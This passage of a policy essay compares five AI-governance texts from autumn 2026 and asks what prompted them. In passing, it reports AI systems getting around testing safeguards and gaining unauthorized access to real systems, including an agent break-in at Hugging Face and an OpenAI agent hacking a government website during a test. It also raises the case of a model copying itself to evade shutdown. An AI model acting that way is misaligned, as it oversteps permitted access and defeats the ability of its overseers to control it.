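Guterres named a limit, set a date and had the support of most countries, but he could not overcome a veto or make armies give up a weapon they wanted. This weakens the argument that the Global Call would have done much better if it had named a limit. Still, his demand gave diplomats something to draft. The chair of the expert group has circulated successive versions of a text that separates weapons to ban from weapons to regulate. The Global Call's supporters have no similar text to debate.

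### Five texts in ten weeks

| Text | Who agreed | Limit | Threshold | Enforcement | Date for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 21 September | 20 countries at first, and the European Commission | No ban; "mandatory" testing before release | "capability thresholds", undefined | A possible institution, to "explore" | None |
| White House accord, 29 September | Six American companies | No ban reported | None reported | Voluntary audits | None reported |
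| Paris Call, 9 November | Six governments and ten companies at first | No ban; a promise to build shutdown mechanisms | None | Left to national authorities | None |
| Guterres's request, 23 November | Nobody yet | None | None | "international oversight", unspecified | Within a year |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Nobody yet; Britain proposed it | Humans must keep control | None | Independent checks, unspecified | Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |

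Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, started the September declaration, according to *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026). The text is in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 signatory countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

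The leaders declared that AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control". They asked companies to develop safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and evaluation by outsiders, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

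The request for testing is more definite than anything in the Global Call, since a company that released a frontier model without testing it would clearly have ignored the leaders. But the leaders did not say which results should stop a release. A company could test a model, find that it was dangerous, disclose the danger and release it anyway. The leaders also asked companies for "mandatory" testing, though only governments can make it mandatory.

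The thresholds are weaker than red lines. If a model crossed a threshold, the institution would call a meeting, whereas crossing a red line means that somebody has broken a rule. A meeting could still be useful without solving the problem, but the leaders have not said what would trigger one.

Campaigners welcomed the declaration and immediately asked for more. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) replied for the Future of Life Institute that calls for pacing and coordination were welcome but the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. By 24 September, AI Safety Connect counted more than 27 heads of state and government among the declaration's signatories. That day it issued its statement on recursive self-improvement with CeSIA and The Future Society. The three groups wanted governments to turn the limits that AI companies set for themselves into a common, independently verified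 threshold. Developers would have to show an independent authority that their most capable systems met safety requirements, even if they used those systems only internally. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish their findings without the companies' permission.

In the same statement, issued 14 weeks before the Global Call's deadline, two of the call's organisers urged governments to open negotiations on international thresholds "now".

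### The White House accord

Five days later, Donald Trump gathered technology executives at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. The accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations.

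The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the pact's commitments include protections against AI systems unintentionally getting into other systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as largely done.

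The accord is not the international agreement that the Global Call's signatories wanted, because no other government took part. Still, it covers more of the leading American developers than *Pacing the Frontier* did, because xAI signed the accord. If Congress later made the four layers compulsory, they could be quite useful to anyone who had a red line to enforce.

The title could confuse people. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "AI". A treaty banning the development of superintelligence would now need to define the term especially carefully for American officials.

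### The Paris Call

On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined them by the next day, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). (The Dutch list leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer that the Canadian one includes. The Dutch text also adds "verification" to the urgent tasks.)

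The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They named the dangers fairly precisely, including cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the loss of control over AI. They also promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations, and policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The commitments include no dates and no level of risk at which a developer must stop.

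Developers did promise to build ways to switch off their models, including models still in training or used only internally. This is the closest the signatories came to a red line. It resembles the "termination principle", an example in the Global Call's FAQ that would ban systems people could not switch off after losing control of them. But the Paris promise covers only operations the developer still controls, so a developer could keep it even if a model copied itself onto somebody else's computers and the copy went on running.

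The other commitments are also easy to meet. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with their existing arrangements. They will comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American, and the American government, which has not signed, prefers them to regulate themselves. Until it sets standards, strict compliance may not require much of them in the United States.

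*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacked teeth. AI Safety Connect, which had issued the September statement with CeSIA, supported the Paris Call through its co-founder Nicolas Miailhe, who also founded The Future Society. Bengio's organisation LawZero supported it too. This may not be a serious quarrel, since one campaigner can back a weak text as a first step while another criticises it to get a stronger one. But such disagreements are to be expected when people have campaigned together without deciding on the least they would accept.

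### Two new dates

In November, with five weeks of 2026 left, Guterres asked countries to develop a "globally inclusive framework" for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He did not repeat the Global Call's deadline. He warned that humanity needed international oversight to retain control of the technology. This demand is also procedural, and it is looser than the Global Call because a framework for managing risks need not prohibit anything.

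A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that Britain would pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

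The meaning of this apparent red line depends on what counts as control. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were already doing more research work than its employees, with people directing them. Burnham's principle might forbid this if people merely approved the agents' plans, or it might permit it as long as somebody could switch the agents off. A ban on AI systems that nobody can switch off would be much easier to check.

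Burnham has also suggested that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. Waiting can be sensible, since a law that matched other countries' rules would be easier for companies to follow. But a government can also use an open-ended international process as a reason to put off a definite rule at home. Habryka had doubted that red lines needed to be international, and this delay supports his doubt.

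### Washington, Beijing and the Security Council

Only the UN Security Council could impose a limit on every country without waiting for them all to sign a treaty, and either the United States or China could veto it. The Council's members discussed AI again on 23 September 2026, a year after the debate that Segerie summarised. The Paris Call cites the 2026 discussion and a G7 meeting on AI as groundwork for cooperation, but mentions no decision from the Council.

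The American government rejected "centralized global governance" of AI at the UN in 2025. A year later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions in Paris, but the United States did not sign. Washington also objects to some limits set by companies. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of War that barred the use of its AI for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. Early in 2026 the company refused to lift either restriction. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to keep the same limits.

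Both restrictions match examples of red lines in the Global Call's FAQ. If the American government did not want to accept them in a contract it could cancel, it would probably be even less willing to accept them in a treaty.

Talks between Washington and Beijing have been friendlier than this suggests, but vague. According to the Global Call's organisers, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the need for guardrails on AI at a summit in 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in mid-September that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting. Its full headline also said not to count the two leaders out.

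Other observers were gloomier, including Brookings, which published *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). On 10 November, Stanford University's AI100 project published its first general report in five years on AI's effects on society. According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), the researchers found that rules were possible only if the United States and China cooperated, and criticised both for treating AI as a contest they had to win. They also complained that declarations from international meetings had no legal force and that attention had moved from safety to the economic benefits of AI.

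That last complaint fits early 2026 better than the autumn. The September declaration and the Paris Call are mainly about safety, though neither is binding.

### What prompted the autumn texts

The leaders who signed in September gave two reasons. The first was that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". This clearly refers to incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The second was that leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The leaders did not mention the Global Call or red lines.

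The Paris Call also lists five earlier efforts as groundwork: the G7's Hiroshima process, the companies' promises in Seoul, the G7 meeting in Evian, the Security Council meeting and the September declaration. The Global Call is missing from this list too, although CeSIA, which started it, is based in Paris.

This is fairly good evidence that the incidents mattered more, but the Global Call could have influenced people who were careful not to mention it. Diplomats may have avoided the phrase "red lines" because it would have scared off some governments, and governments prefer to cite each other rather than campaigners.

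The list of signatories may also reflect its influence. Of the seven countries whose representatives attended the campaign's workshops, three (Canada, Denmark and Singapore) were among the first to sign the September declaration, compared with 20 of the 193 UN members. The other four, Brazil, Britain, India and Japan, did not sign at first. The European Commission also signed. But the organisers had invited countries that were already interested in AI, so many of these governments might have signed without a workshop.

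The timing suggests that the incidents did more than the Global Call to prompt governments to act. The Global Call had a deadline and the support of Nobel laureates and former presidents, but in the ten months after its launch, no group of governments made even a declaration like the one in September. Then AI agents broke into a real company's systems, and five texts followed between September and November. World leaders gather at the UN every September, which explains some of the clustering, but not why they produced nothing similar in 2025.

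In late September, OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website during a test, according to Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026). Basu described the White House accord as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet".

The heads of the AI companies also made it easier for governments to act. By September, Amodei had become the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay selling its shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Employees had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Now some executives were asking for a slower pace too, whereas executives usually tell politicians that limits would ruin their industry. The executives had the same incidents to worry about as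 governments did, so it is hard to say how much their warnings added.

The Global Call probably deserves a little credit for the groundwork. Its organisers had spent a year talking to officials, and CeSIA and The Future Society could respond to the leaders' declaration within three days with specific requests. But Støre and Stubb had already published the declaration, and the two groups would have needed their requests ready much earlier to get them into it.

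### The position in early December

None of the autumn texts meets the request in the Global Call. The leaders' declaration and the Paris Call are international but prohibit no AI use or behaviour. They fall further short than the hypothetical declaration by 120 governments, which listed five red lines. The White House accord is a set of company promises. Guterres and Burnham have asked for agreements that do not yet exist.

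The General Assembly could in theory still pass a resolution this year inviting negotiations on red lines, which is the organisers' more modest hope. It is in session until later in December, but its members would have to move quickly, and the governments most interested in an agreement are now planning for 2027.

Guterres's year and Britain's presidency of the G20 both end around November 2027. These dates are more likely to influence governments than the Global Call's was, because Burnham can draft a text, put it on the agenda and invite other leaders to sign it. His compact at least names human control as its subject. But if the incidents stop and the public loses interest, governments will face as few consequences for missing these dates as they did for missing the last one.
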